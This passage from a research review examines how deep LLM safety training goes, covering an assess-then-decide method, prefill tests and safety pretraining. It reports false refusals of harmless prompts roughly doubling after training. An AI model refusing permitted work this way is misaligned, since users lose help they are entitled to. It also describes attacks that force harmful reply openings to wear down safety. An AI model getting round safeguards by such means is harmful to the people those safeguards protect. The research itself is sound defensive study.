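On five sets of harmful conversations, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave safe replies 59.9% of the time. Instructions to assess and decide before replying raised this to 66.3%, and training raised it to 90.4%. For Qwen3-8B, the figures were 46.1%, 71.8% and 93.4%. False refusals of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones also rose, from 10.0% to 20.4% in Llama and from 7.2% to 26.4% in Qwen.

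Leaving out the decision did far more damage than leaving out the assessment. The method also worked when the researchers trained the model only on the text up to the decision, not on the reply. Once the model has written the decision, it tends to write a reply that fits it, much as base models complete a refusal after a stock opening. Here the tendency to continue text helps safety if the decision is right.

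The researchers overrode the decision to test how far the reply depends on it. When they forced a decision to refuse, even the untrained models always replied safely. When they forced a decision to comply, the untrained models mostly became unsafe but the trained ones remained much safer, so training had changed more than the choice of one word.

The researchers then forced a decision to refuse and followed it with the start of a harmful reply. The untrained models lost most of their safety after a few tokens. With the same training, the Llama model's safety declined gradually, but the Qwen model was little better than its untrained version once the harmful text grew longer. *ShallowDefend* calls its protection "shallow by construction".

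The earlier finding that divergence spreads across the assessment comes from comparing trained and untrained versions of a chat model, both of which write an assessment. But both versions diverge sharply from the original chat model, which answers immediately, from the first token, largely because of the new format. None of these comparisons includes a model straight from pretraining.

### Safety in the pretraining data

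Wei and colleagues' explanation of forced openings depends on what the pretraining text contains, which developers can change. *Safety Pretraining* and *Beyond Safe Data* do this by adding refusals or reflections on safety. If pretraining includes enough passages in which harmful text stops and an objection follows, stopping to object becomes a plausible continuation of a harmful answer.

Token depth is then no longer a good measure of safety. Suppose a base model recovers from harmful openings 60% of the time, and later training leaves this unchanged. The base and finished models would not diverge at those points, so the training would look extremely shallow on a graph. If safety training raised another model's recovery rate from 1% to 30%, the divergence would be clear, even though the finished model would be less safe than the first. Low divergence shows only that later training changed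 little, not whether there was much left to change.

The opposition view would also need restating for such models, because continuing text and refusing would no longer come from separate earlier and later stages of training. The two could still compete on a particular request.

### What outsiders can learn about frontier models

Researchers can run all these comparisons on small open models because they have the weights, and usually the base model too. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not release the base versions of their leading models. Most of the available evidence from these companies consists of individual cases, such as the late refusal traced in Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude Sonnet 4.5's changes of subject. These cases show that commercial models can turn away from harmful text already under way, but not how often they do so.

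A published recovery rate would still not show whether the behaviour came from pretraining or later training. If a frontier model recovered from 90% of harmful openings and its base model from 5%, later training would account for most of the recovery. If the base model already recovered from 85%, most of it would come from pretraining. If the test were run on a deployed service, the rate might also include the effect of separate filters that stop harmful text.

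The companies could settle much of this by giving the same partly written answers to a base model and to checkpoints from each stage of its later training. Anthropic has already compared base models with finished assistants in its work on personas. If a model's pretraining included many refusals, the test would also need a second base model, trained without them, as a control.
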